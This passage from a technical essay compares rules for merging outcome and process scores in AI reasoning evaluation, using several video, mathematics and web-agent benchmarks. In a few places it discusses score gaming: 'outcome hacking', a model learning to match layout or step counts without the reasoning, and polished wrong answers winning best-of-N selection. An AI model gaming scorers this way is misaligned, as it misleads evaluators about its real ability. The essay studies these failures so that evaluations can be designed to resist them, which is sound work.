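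They also write that the headline formula matches the human order except that two adjacent models are swapped, but in their table the formula and people rank seven of the 11 models differently. For example, the formula ranks the 8-second Sora 2 third, and people rank it fifth. The formula orders 51 of the 55 pairs of models as people do, compared with 49 for accuracy alone.

Wu and colleagues call their exponent of 0.8 "an empirical optimum". It gave the highest correlation of the several they tried on these 11 models, but no separate set of models confirms it. The correlation is 0.945 with an exponent of 0.9 and 0.936 with 0.7, differences as small as those between the rules. With so few models, another of these nearly equal formulas would probably come out best in a different sample.

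### Why the minimum did badly

Every generator had a lower process score than accuracy, so the minimum always equalled the process score and had the same correlation with the human ranking. The test shows that the process score alone predicted this human ranking less well than a mixture of the two scores did. It doesn't show how the minimum behaves when some models are weak on outcome and others on process, which is where it would differ most from an average.

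LTX2.3 accounts for much of the poor result. It is last in the human ranking but seventh on process, which contributes 16 of the 38 points in the minimum's sum of squared rank differences (Σd²). The open models' process scores on the 80 cases are all between about 9% and 12%, so different answers to a few questions could move a model several places.

Other figures in the same paper allow a cleaner comparison. Wu and colleagues scored the same 11 entries again to choose how many frames per second the judge should see, and they published the accuracy for each question type. These figures give a pure outcome score, which Wu and colleagues did not use when they compared the rules. Applying the rules to these figures gives the following correlations with the human ranking.

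| Score, recalculated from the four question types | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Outcome alone | 0.90 |
| Process alone, and the minimum | 0.89 |
| Equal arithmetic mean of outcome and process | 0.945 |
| Equal geometric mean of outcome and process | 0.945 |

The arithmetic and geometric means now give the same order, although Kling and Wan2.6 are almost tied under the arithmetic mean. Either mean agrees with the human ranking slightly better than the outcome or process score alone. The minimum is again identical to the process score, but it now agrees with the human ranking almost as well as the outcome score does, mainly because LTX2.3 falls to tenth on process. The open models' accuracies in this run are close to their results on the full benchmark of over 400 cases, so their order is probably more reliable here than on the 80 shared cases.

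This is weak evidence for combining the two scores and almost none for any particular way of combining them. Wu and colleagues also apply their formula to averages, so the combined score cannot show whether the same videos have both good endings and good processes.

### What the human ranking measures

A high correlation is useful only if the human ranking reflects the quality that the score is meant to measure. Temporal consistency and aesthetics make up 60% of each human total. Because the total is an arithmetic mean, an attractive video with poor reasoning can score higher than a plain one with better reasoning. Anyone who believes that appearance should never compensate for poor reasoning would have to reject this ranking as a standard.

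The companion quality score in *WorldReasonBench* is a clear example of the problem. A model rates each video on the same three qualities as the annotators, and Wu and colleagues tried 231 combinations of weights for the score.

| Weights on reasoning, consistency, aesthetics | Correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 (the annotators' weights) | 0.973 |
| Equal | 0.973 |
| Reasoning only | 0.982 |
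| Aesthetics only | 0.982 |
| Consistency only | 0.809 |
| 0.50, 0.05, 0.45 | 1.000 |

Ranking the generators by how good their videos look agrees with people exactly as well as ranking them by reasoning alone, and better than the headline formula, which includes questions about causes and the order of events. Generators that reason better about a scene evidently tend to make better-looking videos too, so a ranking of whole models cannot separate the two qualities. Weights of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45 get a perfect score, but giving consistency only 5% of the total is hard to justify, which shows the risk of searching for weights on just 11 models.

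The judge's marks are also hard to separate within single videos. Its reasoning marks had a correlation of 0.74 with its aesthetics marks and 0.77 with its consistency marks. When Wu and colleagues asked for each mark in a separate call, these correlations fell to 0.50 and 0.38, but the total's correlation with human marks across videos also fell, from 0.63 to 0.56. They suggest that annotators' own marks are linked in the same way, since a video that fails on reasoning also tends to get lower marks for the rest. If so, a judge can gain agreement with people by sharing their halo effect (the tendency to let one good or bad quality influence the marks for all the others), which would be a poor reason to prefer its process score.

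### Right endings after wrong processes

The ranking test does not show how often outcome and process scores disagree. *VIPER* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured this for video generators on tasks such as drawing a path through a maze, rolling a die along a track and writing out the solution to a mathematics problem. It uses the term "outcome hacking" for a video that reaches the right result through an invalid process, such as drawing a line through a wall to reach the exit of a maze. Although the term suggests a deliberate trick, the measurement records only the mismatch, and would count such a video even if the generator had never been trained on such scores.

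The benchmark began with a pilot of 50 tasks, chosen because the process matters to the answer. The full version has 309 tasks of 16 kinds, and a language model that can read images judges frames sampled from each video. The outcome passes if at least one frame reaches the goal, and the process passes only if every frame obeys the task's rules. The combined score is 1 if both pass and 0 otherwise, which is the same result that the product, the minimum or a gate would give.

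| Test | Generator | Right ending | Right ending, wrong process | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 50 tasks | Veo 3.1 | 66% | 36% | 30% |
| Pilot, 50 tasks | Sora 2 | 70% | 46% | 24% |
| Full benchmark, 309 tasks | Veo 3.1 | 56.1% | 35.8% | 20.3% |
| Full benchmark, 309 tasks | Sora 2 | 47.0% | 23.7% | 23.3% |

On the full benchmark, 64% of Veo's right endings and 50% of Sora's followed a wrong process, compared with about 16% of the right answers in the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues labelled. An outcome score therefore overstates the performance of these video generators far more than that of the language models in that study.

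Requiring both parts also changes which generator leads. In the pilot, Sora 2 leads on endings, but Veo 3.1 leads once the process also counts. On the full benchmark, the reverse happens. The other four generators on the full benchmark keep the same order either way, so the correlation between the two rankings is 0.94. A high rank correlation can therefore hide a change in first place, which is often all that a buyer or developer cares about.

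The process score depends heavily on how many sampled frames the judge checks, because every frame has to pass and each extra one is another chance to fail.

| Frames judged per second | Veo 3.1, both right | Sora 2, both right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.2% | 28.0% |
| 1 | 20.3% | 23.3% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 21.9% |

The two generators score the same at one frame every two seconds, but Sora 2 leads by 6.5 points at two frames per second. This is an effect of step aggregation, because requiring every frame to pass means taking the minimum over frames. The effect changes the combined score more than any change of merging rule did in *WorldReasonBench*.

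Some of the process failures have little to do with reasoning. Li, Gu and colleagues describe generators that solve a chess problem in the first second or two and then keep moving pieces because the video has a fixed length. Others alter the background or produce unreadable text. A strict rule counts all of these as failures, just as it would a line drawn through a wall. That may be right for someone who needs a usable video, but it makes the figures an upper estimate of how often a video reaches the right ending through bad reasoning.

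### Re-scoring the same results under another rule

Researchers can run a simpler check without human rankings by keeping the measurements fixed, changing the formula that combines them, and seeing whether the models' ranking changes. Two recent benchmarks report such checks. Neither merges outcome and process scores, but the arithmetic is the same for any two component scores.

*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of prompting language models on moral questions. It merged a competence score M, for agreement with labelled moral judgements, with a safety score S, for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The merged score is a weighted harmonic mean, (1 + β²)MS / (β²M + S), which puts more weight on safety as β rises. When β changed from 0.5 to 2, the same three prompting methods stayed on top and only the first two swapped places.

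They publish M and S for each method, so the other merging rules are easy to apply. The arithmetic and geometric means rank the ten methods identically. The harmonic mean swaps one pair of neighbours, and even the minimum has a correlation of 0.94 with the arithmetic mean. The rules agree because the scores are widely spread. The best method scores 0.967 for competence and 0.686 for safety, while one of the worst scores 0.143 and 0.500, and no reasonable rule would reverse their order.

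The four language models in the study are closer together, and there the rule does matter.

| Model | Competence | Safety | Rank by arithmetic mean | Rank by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.800 | 0.710 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.722 | 0.596 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.688 | 0.626 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.621 | 0.639 | 4 | 3 |

Changing the weight has a similar effect. Claude ranks second when β is 0.5 and fourth when β is 2. Thomas and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the three lowest-ranked models at β = 1, so the order of those models is uncertain even if the rule stays the same.

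*VisualArtifactSpec 1.0* (Ouyang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine combinations of a model and its working tools on 211 design tasks, such as making slides or a web page. Meeting the stated requirements earns up to 50 points. The requirements are grouped, and a group earns its points only if every check in it passes. The quality of the work then adds or subtracts up to 50 points.

They re-scored the results in three ways: with a linear scale for the quality ratings, with equal weights for the four kinds of quality, and with credit for each passed check instead of each complete group. The eight combinations they compared under all three stayed in the same order, though their scores changed. The linear scale raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 7.31 points, and credit for each passed check raised Claude Sonnet 5's by 3.14.

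Crediting single checks is the most relevant of the three changes, because it replaces an all-or-nothing rule with an average. But Ouyang and colleagues always added the scores for requirements and quality, so they did not test multiplying them or taking the lower of the two. Their totals also range from 42 to 71 points, so scores could shift considerably without changing the order of the models. The order could also be stable but wrong, because GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the top-ranked model, and none of the three changes would remove any bias towards its own work.

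### Choosing a rule by its consistency

An evaluator can also choose the rule that gives the most repeatable ranking. An evaluator with several raters splits them at random into two halves, computes every model's combined score from each half, and measures how well the two rankings agree. After repeating this many times, the evaluator keeps the rule with the highest average agreement. This method penalises rules that amplify the raters' errors, and it does not rely on an outside ranking that may reward answers for looking good.

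However, a rule can be consistent because it ignores whatever is hard to judge. Suppose models' outcome and process scores vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. An answer key gives the outcome exactly, while each half of the raters measures the process with an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 0.1. The scores from the two halves then have a correlation of 0.5 for process alone, 0.67 for the equal arithmetic mean and 1 for outcome alone, so choosing the most consistent rule would discard the process score.

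The annotators' marks in *WorldReasonBench* show a mild form of this. Wu and colleagues report agreement between annotators as Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read on the same scale as Cohen's kappa. Alpha is 0.723 for reasoning quality and 0.744 for the weighted total, which adds consistency and aesthetics. By this test the total is the better score, although more than half of it measures something other than reasoning. Agreement is therefore a sensible way to choose between rules only after the evaluator has decided how much the process should count.

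## Comparisons with human marks on individual solutions

Rankings of whole models use average marks, which hide errors on single solutions. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested an automatic grader on olympiad proofs by 14 models. The grader's average mark for each model had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with the human experts' average on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. (Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of marks follow a straight line.) The paper still recommends a human check wherever the mark on an individual proof matters. Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning use the score of each solution, so they depend on the grader agreeing with human marks on individual solutions.

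### From step scores to a process score

Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of step aggregation in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*. They trained seven evaluators, called ReasonEval, on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had released. For each step, an evaluator estimates the probability that it is positive (correct and useful), neutral (correct but makes no progress) or negative (wrong). A step's validity is the probability that it is positive or neutral, and its redundancy is the probability that it is neutral. The solution's overall scores are the lowest validity and the highest redundancy among its steps.

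To test validity, Xia and colleagues used 159 solutions that all reach the right answer. Undergraduates with a solid mathematical background found a wrong step in 83 of them and none in the other 76. An outcome score would be 1 for all 159, so any merging rule that rewards better steps would rank them by process score alone. The test therefore isolates step aggregation. To test redundancy, Xia and colleagues used 150 solutions with redundant steps and 150 without.

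The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) in percent. For validity, this is the chance that an evaluator scores a random sound solution above a random flawed one, and guessing would give 50. The minimum has two columns because the paper contains two sets of figures for it.

| Evaluator's base model | Validity: min, as compared | Validity: min, main results | Validity: arithmetic | Validity: geometric | Redundancy: max | Redundancy: arithmetic | Redundancy: geometric |
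|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 80.0 | 79.5 | 74.0 | 73.5 | 62.8 | 65.5 | 66.6 |
| WizardMath-7B-V1.0 | 83.9 | 81.9 | 80.3 | 78.3 | 65.6 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.7 | 85.1 | 76.5 | 80.2 | 63.4 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
| Llemma-7B | 90.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 82.5 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 63.2 |
| Abel-7B-002 | 90.5 | 86.2 | 83.5 | 85.6 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 65.3 |
| WizardMath-7B-V1.1 | 89.5 | 87.5 | 84.3 | 87.9 | 64.8 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
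| Llemma-34B | 92.8 | 90.8 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 62.7 | 64.2 | 64.2 |

In the published comparison, the minimum beats the arithmetic mean on validity by 6.0 points on average and the geometric mean by 4.9. But the minimum's column is identical to the paper's results for a different task, finding which step is wrong. When the main results for whole solutions are used instead, its average lead over the geometric mean falls to 2.4 points, and for the three best evaluators the two are within 0.6 points of each other. The arithmetic mean's column also repeats other results, those of another scoring scheme. The minimum is probably still the better choice for validity, but by less than the paper suggests.

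The minimum also has an advantage because the human label calls a solution invalid if any step is wrong, and the minimum applies the same logic to the evaluator's scores. By that reasoning, the maximum should do best on redundancy, but both averages slightly beat it for all seven evaluators.

Noise in the step scores is a likely reason. The evaluators detect redundancy much less well than invalid steps, and a maximum picks up the largest error. Suppose a concise ten-step solution has nine steps scored 0.1 for redundancy and one misjudged at 0.5, while a padded solution has seven steps at 0.1 and three at 0.4. The concise solution has the higher maximum, 0.5 against 0.4, so it is wrongly ranked as more redundant. The arithmetic mean correctly ranks the padded solution as more redundant, 0.19 against 0.14.

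A plain average of scores can agree fairly well with human marks. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini mark solutions from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality, and averaged the four. On 500 samples that ten annotators marked blind, the Spearman correlation with the human marks was 0.73, and 78% of marks were within one point. The 78% is less impressive than it sounds, because two marks drawn at random from a five-point scale are within one point of each other 52% of the time.

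Their data also suggest that the choice of average matters little here. Faithfulness, coherence and utility correlate with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, so most ways of combining them would rank the solutions in nearly the same order. The choice of scorer matters much more. A process reward model's scores correlated at only 0.15 with this average over all solutions, rising to 0.78 over those where the solving model was most confident.

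### A human mark with its own merging rule

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, collected human marks that cover both the answer and the steps. Their benchmark has 150 mathematical puzzles, each with a short list of the claims that a correct solution needs, usually about five. Fourteen models produced 2,100 solutions, and three annotators with degrees in mathematics or related fields marked them out of 10:

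- Steps earn up to 7 points, in proportion to how many of the listed steps the solution covers correctly.
- A right final answer earns 3 points and a wrong one earns 0.
- Annotators deduct up to 1 point each for redundancy, for lack of rigour and for an early first error. With N listed steps and the first critical error at step k, the last deduction is 1 − (k − 1)/N.

Here are three possible solutions to a puzzle with five listed steps, leaving out any deductions for redundancy and rigour.

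| Solution | Steps | Answer | First-error deduction | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right throughout | 7.0 | 3 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Slip in the last step | 5.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 5.4 |
| One good step, then a lucky answer | 1.4 | 3 | 0.8 | 3.6 |

Apart from the deductions, this is a weighted arithmetic mean with an outcome weight of 0.3. At that weight, a wrong answer outranks a right one if its process score is more than about 0.43 higher. We can't tell from the marks whether people prefer the arithmetic mean, because Zheng and colleagues had chosen it for their annotators.

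The Hazard-aware Chain-based Rule Score (HCRS) is an automatic score based on a verdict of 0 or 1 for each step. Gemini-3-Pro gives these verdicts by comparing the steps with the listed claims, and it accepts paraphrases. HCRS is 10 times the share of valid steps, minus two deductions, with a minimum of 0. The first deduction applies when the number of steps, n, differs from the reference number, L. It equals 4r·eʳ, where r = |n − L| / L, multiplied by 1.5 if the solution is too short and capped at 3 points. The second is up to 5 points for the first error, and is largest when that error comes early. An optional "holistic" score combines HCRS, weighted 0.7, with the answer, weighted 0.3.

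These deductions are large. If the reference has five steps, a flawless solution in eight steps loses 3 points and gets 7. If the judge rejects only its first step, seven eighths of the steps are still valid, but the score falls to 8.75 − 3 − 5 = 0.75.

HCRS had a Pearson correlation of 0.64 with the human marks, so it accounts for about 41% of their variation. The comparison is slightly mismatched, since HCRS scores only the process while the human mark includes 3 points for the answer. Zheng and colleagues also chose the deduction sizes by searching for the best match to human preferences on a validation set.

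They then tried the same deductions on judges that see the right answer but no list of steps. The correlation with human marks rose from 0.637 to 0.642 for Gemini-3-Pro, and from 0.604 to 0.633 for a small process reward model trained on Gemini-3-Pro's labels. So even a large change to the formula barely affects agreement when a strong judge labels the steps.

The Gemini judge without the list agreed with human marks more closely than HCRS did, scoring 0.608 against 0.436 on weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because the judge, like people, accepts valid solutions that take unexpected routes. HCRS may also have scored lower because it is harsh. Its deductions average about 3 points, and weighted kappa falls when one marker is consistently stricter, whereas a correlation does not.

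Zheng and colleagues conclude that scoring only answers overestimates reasoning, because the holistic score averages 4.36 out of 10 while the best model scores 5.8 on answers alone. I would not put much weight on that comparison, since models score between 6.58 and 8.50 under the small process reward model, which simply averages its step verdicts.

 The same set of puzzles makes reasoning look worse than the answers under one formula and better under the other.

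The same caution applies to their count of lucky guesses. Of 996 solutions with a right answer, 66 (6.6%) had an HCRS of 3 or less. This count would include the eight-step solution above, which has one rejected step. It would miss a five-step solution with an error only in its last step, because that solution keeps 8 points and then loses less than 5 for its first error, which leaves it above 3.

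### How far annotators agree with each other

People also disagree about single solutions, and they disagree more about the process than the outcome. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, measured this for agents that operate websites. Their verifier reports two separate scores. The process score is the share of points earned on a list of criteria for the task, and the outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall can get full marks for process and 0 for outcome.

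Two annotators judged each run of Fara-7B, a small web agent, before seeing the verifier's verdict. These results cover the 103 runs used to compare them.

| Judgement | Annotators agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: success or failure | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Process: success or failure | 72.8% | 0.45 |
| Process: score of at least 0.8 | 68.9% | 0.36 |

With so few runs, each kappa has a standard error of 0.08 or 0.09, so the gap between 0.57 and 0.45 could be due to chance. But Yeadon and colleagues found the same pattern in physics solutions.

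This disagreement limits how well any score can match human marks. The two annotators' process scores, before any threshold was applied, had a correlation of 0.62. If their errors are independent, even a perfect process score could have a correlation of only √0.62, or about 0.79, with one annotator, and about 0.87 with the average of the two. The verifier's process score had a correlation of 0.61 with single annotators, which is about the same as the correlation between the two annotators but well below the 0.79 limit.

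A combined score inherits the disagreement, and the merging rule determines how much of it. Suppose two annotators agree that the outcome is 1 but give the process 0.75 and 0.85:

- The equal-weight arithmetic mean gives 0.875 and 0.925, a difference of 0.05.
- The product and the minimum give 0.75 and 0.85, a difference of 0.10.
- A gate that counts the outcome only if the process reaches 0.8 gives 0 and 1.

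Strict rules, such as the product, also magnify disagreement about the outcome. With a process score of 0.8, changing the outcome from 1 to 0 lowers the arithmetic mean by 0.5 and the product by 0.8. The annotators disagreed on the outcome in a fifth of runs, so lower agreement with people is weak evidence against a strict rule, because part of the drop comes from the annotators' own inconsistency.

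Rosset and colleagues report that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This holds for process scores, where kappa is 0.43 between the verifier and annotators and 0.36 to 0.45 between annotators. For outcome scores, the reported kappa of 0.58 uses labels that annotators gave after reading the verifier's verdict. With the labels they gave before seeing it, kappa is only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators, mainly because the verifier failed 62% of the runs that people had passed.

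Some of the later agreement came from annotators correcting real mistakes. One task was to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator trusted the agent because it had set the right filters, but the verifier identified a cheaper car in the filtered results. However, 31 of the 34 changed outcome judgements went from success to failure. A detailed explanation can persuade people whether or not it is right, so only the blind labels are independent of the verifier.

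The list of criteria can matter more than the merging rule. An older version of the verifier added requirements that the user never stated, such as links to the songs that an agent found on Spotify. On that task, the agent earned 5 of 9 points under the old list and 5 of 6 under the new one, so its process score rose from 0.56 to 0.83, above the 0.8 threshold for success.

Evaluators also have to decide how to score the consequences of an early mistake. One task asked for the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest surname, and the agent chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. Rosset and colleagues' verifier deducts points for the wrong choice but gives credit for then finding Timberlake's net worth. HCRS instead penalizes early errors most heavily. Two process scores can therefore differ widely on the same run even when both scorers have read it correctly.

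### How often outcome and process disagree

When the outcome and process scores are each either 0 or 1, merging rules differ only on solutions where the two scores don't match. For those solutions, the equal-weight arithmetic mean gives 0.5 and the minimum gives 0. If 2% of a model's solutions have mismatched scores, its average score out of 100 is 1 point higher under the arithmetic mean than under the minimum. If 30% do, the difference is 15 points.

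*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the mismatch rate for solving problems from MATH-500, a standard set of competition mathematics, with the rate for judging pairs of answers, where a model writes a critique of two responses and says which is better. The next table shows these results alongside those of other studies.

| Task | What counts as a flawed process | Share of right answers with a flawed process |
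|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 problems (Wang, Wang and colleagues) | A model's verdict that the solution is invalid | Very low |
| Mathematical puzzles (Zheng and colleagues) | HCRS of 3 or less | 6.6% |
| Hard physics questions (Yeadon and colleagues) | Any error in the reasoning | 16% |
| Competition mathematics, two older models (Xia and colleagues) | Any wrong step, checked by people | 28% and 29% |
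| Judging pairs of answers (Wang, Wang and colleagues) | Critique that does not match a human critique | 26% to 44% |

Wang, Wang and colleagues explain the contrast between their two tasks by the number of possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly on half the cases and guesses on the rest. With two options, it gets half of its guesses right, so a third of its right answers are lucky. With a thousand equally likely options, only about 0.1% of its right answers are lucky.

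Their method probably overstates the rate for pairs, because it counts a critique as flawed if it finds a real fault other than the one the human found. But asking a model directly whether a critique was sound was less accurate. On 49 critiques labelled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 36 and GPT-4o-mini on 13, while the better versions of the matching method were right on 45 or 46.

Differences in definition, rather than in the number of possible answers, partly explain why the rates within mathematics differ so much. The MATH-500 figure comes from a single verdict on each whole solution, while HCRS can fall below 3 because of an early error and a few extra steps. Xia and colleagues' annotators counted any wrong step, however harmless.

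The share of right answers that come from flawed reasoning also depends on how strong the model is. Suppose flawed reasoning reaches the right answer 4% of the time. If a model reasons soundly on 10% of problems, about 26% of its right answers come from flawed reasoning. If it reasons soundly on 90%, that share falls to 0.4%. The two older models that Xia and colleagues checked by hand solved just 15% and 11% of the problems, so we would expect a high share of their right answers to come from flawed reasoning.

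Some wrong steps are also less serious than others. In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics teaching experts label whether each step was relevant to the problem and coherent, meaning that it followed from the steps before it. Among solutions to grade-school problems with at least one incorrect step, 52% of those whose steps were all relevant and coherent still reached the right answer, compared with 24% of the rest. On such solutions, a process score based on relevance and coherence would therefore disagree with the outcome less often than one based on correctness.

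The two lowest rates in the table come from Gemini models. Model markers can give too many marks to a solution that reaches the correct answer. *RealMath-Eval* describes a geometry solution that has the correct final area but omits several required steps.

In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), Gemini filled in algebra that a student had left out and gave full marks, while the human grader marked only what the student had written. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 0.9 out of 1 to a proof about graphs that never stated that the graph must be connected. A human expert gave it 0.5 because of this omission. Mismatch rates that rely on such lenient graders may therefore be too low. Not all automatic graders lean this way, however. The one in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) scored 10.8% of proofs over a point too high and 12.2% over a point too low.

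Web agents mostly show the opposite mismatch, a good process with a failed outcome. Rosset and colleagues' verifier scored two agents on three benchmarks, and in all six cases more runs passed on process than on outcome. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points (79.4% against 71.0%) to 24 (63.5% against 39.9%), so at least that share of runs passed on process but failed on outcome. The choice between a strict rule and an average matters a lot here, because a strict rule gives 0 to an agent that did everything right but was blocked by a login wall.

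### Solutions written without the score in mind

No model in these comparisons wrote its solutions to raise the score being tested. In ordinary solutions, careful layout and sound reasoning tend to go together, so a scorer that responds partly to layout can still agree well with people. The proof grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* gives too much credit to proofs whose sections and lemmas closely follow the marking scheme. One of Rosset and colleagues' annotators admitted a similar tendency to trust work that looked methodical.

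A model in training could learn to produce the layout without the reasoning. Under HCRS, it could gain up to 3 points just by splitting or joining steps to match the number in the reference. The correlation of 0.64 with human marks was measured on ordinary solutions, so we can't tell from it how closely HCRS scores and human marks would agree once a model had learned to do this.

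## Choosing among candidate answers with a combined score

Best-of-N selection puts mild optimisation pressure on a score, even though it does not train the model. It keeps only the highest-scoring solution, so a rare scoring mistake that favours a wrong answer can decide the result.

### How a rare wrong solution comes to win

Suppose a model attempts one problem many times, and a judge without an answer key estimates the outcome and process scores of each attempt. The attempts fall into three groups.

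| Kind of solution | Share of attempts | Outcome score | Process score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary wrong | 39% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Polished wrong | 1% | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.725 | 0.67 |

Under the arithmetic mean, the polished wrong solution wins whenever it appears among the N samples, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99^N.

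| N | Arithmetic mean picks the polished wrong solution | Arithmetic mean picks a right one | Geometric mean picks a right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 4% | 94% | 97% |
| 16 | 15% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 64 | 47% | 53% | over 99.9% |
| 256 | 92% | 8% | over 99.9% |

The first few samples help a lot because they almost guarantee that at least one solution is right. After about five, more samples mainly increase the chance of drawing the polished wrong solution. The geometric mean avoids this problem here because the low outcome score brings the polished solution's combined score below 0.70. It would not help against a wrong solution that scored 0.8 on both parts, which would beat the right ones under any of the means, the product or the minimum.

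Real scorers can behave like this. *Let's Verify Step by Step* reports that on the easiest fifth of problems, its outcome-trained scorer did slightly worse as the number of samples grew, while its step-trained scorer did not. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* reports a larger decline. When a PRM from the RLHFlow project chose the answer, average accuracy rose from 38.2% with one sample to 40.2% with two, then fell to 35.5% with 64, which is worse than not selecting at all. With a much larger PRM in the same test, accuracy kept rising and reached 50.6%.

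The spread of an answer's scores can matter more than their average. A theorem in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the highest-scoring answer is chosen. If some wrong answer's scores have a wider spread than the right answer's, the chance of choosing the right answer approaches zero as N grows.

For example, suppose 60% of samples are right, with scores averaging 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and 10% share the same wrong answer, with scores averaging 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Above a score of 0.9, that wrong answer is about 20 times as common as the right one. But scores that high are so rare that this effect would dominate only with thousands of samples.

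### Turning step scores into one number

The usual rules for combining step scores date from the first PRMs. Lightman and colleagues tried the product and the minimum. The documentation of scorio, a software library for choosing among sampled answers, also credits the minimum to Math-Shepherd, a 2024 PRM trained on automatically generated step labels. Scorio also offers the mean, the maximum and the last step's score, which is the default.

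Multiplying step scores penalizes long solutions because every factor below 1 lowers the product. A sound solution of 20 steps, all scored 0.95, gets about 0.36, which is lower than the 0.41 for a five-step solution with one doubtful step at 0.5 and four at 0.95.

| Step aggregation | 20 sound steps | 5 steps, one doubtful | Solution chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.36 | 0.41 | Short, doubtful |
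| Geometric mean | 0.95 | 0.84 | Long, sound |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.95 | 0.86 | Long, sound |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.50 | Long, sound |
| Last step (not the doubtful one) | 0.95 | 0.95 | Tie |

The penalty would be correct if each score were a true probability and errors at different steps were independent, since 20 steps that each have a 5% risk of error carry a high total risk. But if a PRM never gives more than 0.95 even to trivial steps, a carefully written solution will look risky. Splitting one step into two would lower the solution's score without changing the argument.

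Deleting a step can raise the product for the same reason. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) took fixed pools of 32 solutions per problem, deleted one step from a solution and put the shortened version into the pool in place of another candidate. In all 14 combinations of seven scorers and two problem sets, the selected solution changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The difference was 0.7 points for a Qwen PRM on grade-school problems, but 26.7 for a small general reward model that Zheng had adapted to score steps.

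On the original pools, the choice of rule made almost no difference to accuracy with the Qwen PRM. The product and the geometric mean both picked a right answer on 447 of 500 grade-school problems. On 500 competition problems, the product did so on 372 and the geometric mean on 369. Yet the two rules picked different solutions on 121 of the grade-school problems and 216 of the competition problems. Checking only final answers misses most of these differences, because both solutions usually had the right answer.

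### Averaging an outcome verdict and a process verdict

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* tested selecting answers by a weighted arithmetic mean of their outcome and process scores, with the outcome weight α set to 0.5.

Three language models each wrote solutions to problems from seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and code. A reasoning model then judged each of eight solutions per problem twice, once as a whole for the outcome score and once step by step for the process score. The researchers used judges with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

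| Score used to choose among eight solutions | Accuracy, 7B judge | Accuracy, 32B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (a single sample) | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| Process score alone | 48.3% | 50.3% |
| Outcome score alone | 48.7% | 51.1% |
| Equal-weight average | 50.1% | 52.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from using a judge at all. Merging the outcome and process scores adds 1.4 points over the outcome score alone with the small judge and 0.9 with the large one. The paper's 96% interval for best-of-8 accuracy with the large judge is much wider than these gains, running from 47.6% to 55.6%, though comparing the scores on the same solutions should measure the difference more precisely. The merged score also averages two judgements, while each single score uses one. Averaging two outcome verdicts might also help, but the best-of-N results don't test this.

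An appendix varies α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The best value gave more weight to the outcome score, and accuracy fell when the process weight exceeded 0.5. The paper attributes this to the process score acting as a tie-breaker. The judge's outcome scores are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so many candidates are practically tied.

This fits the arithmetic in the second section, where a wrong answer can outrank a right one only if α is below 0.5. The decline therefore begins at about the weight where the process score can override the outcome verdict instead of only breaking ties.

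The researchers tested the tie-breaker idea with a gate. They kept only solutions with an outcome score above 0.99 and chose the one with the highest process score. This was clearly more accurate than the outcome score alone and almost identical to the average, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer either the gate or the average. The gate takes less work, because the judge checks the steps only of solutions that pass. The researchers did not test a geometric mean or a minimum of the two scores.

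The process judge is stricter than the outcome judge. It rejects more solutions with right answers, but those it accepts are more likely to be right. It did better than the outcome judge on easier problems, where plenty of right solutions remain even after it rejects a few. The outcome judge did better on hard problems, where perhaps one candidate in eight is right. Combining the two scores also helped most on hard problems, because the process score could reject wrong solutions that the outcome judge had accepted.

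The researchers read 90 solutions that had right answers but in which the 7B judge had flagged a step, and found that the step contained a real error in 44% of them. Rejecting such a solution does not raise the accuracy score, so the best α for finding right answers probably puts too little weight on the process for someone who also wants sound reasoning.

### Letting every candidate vote

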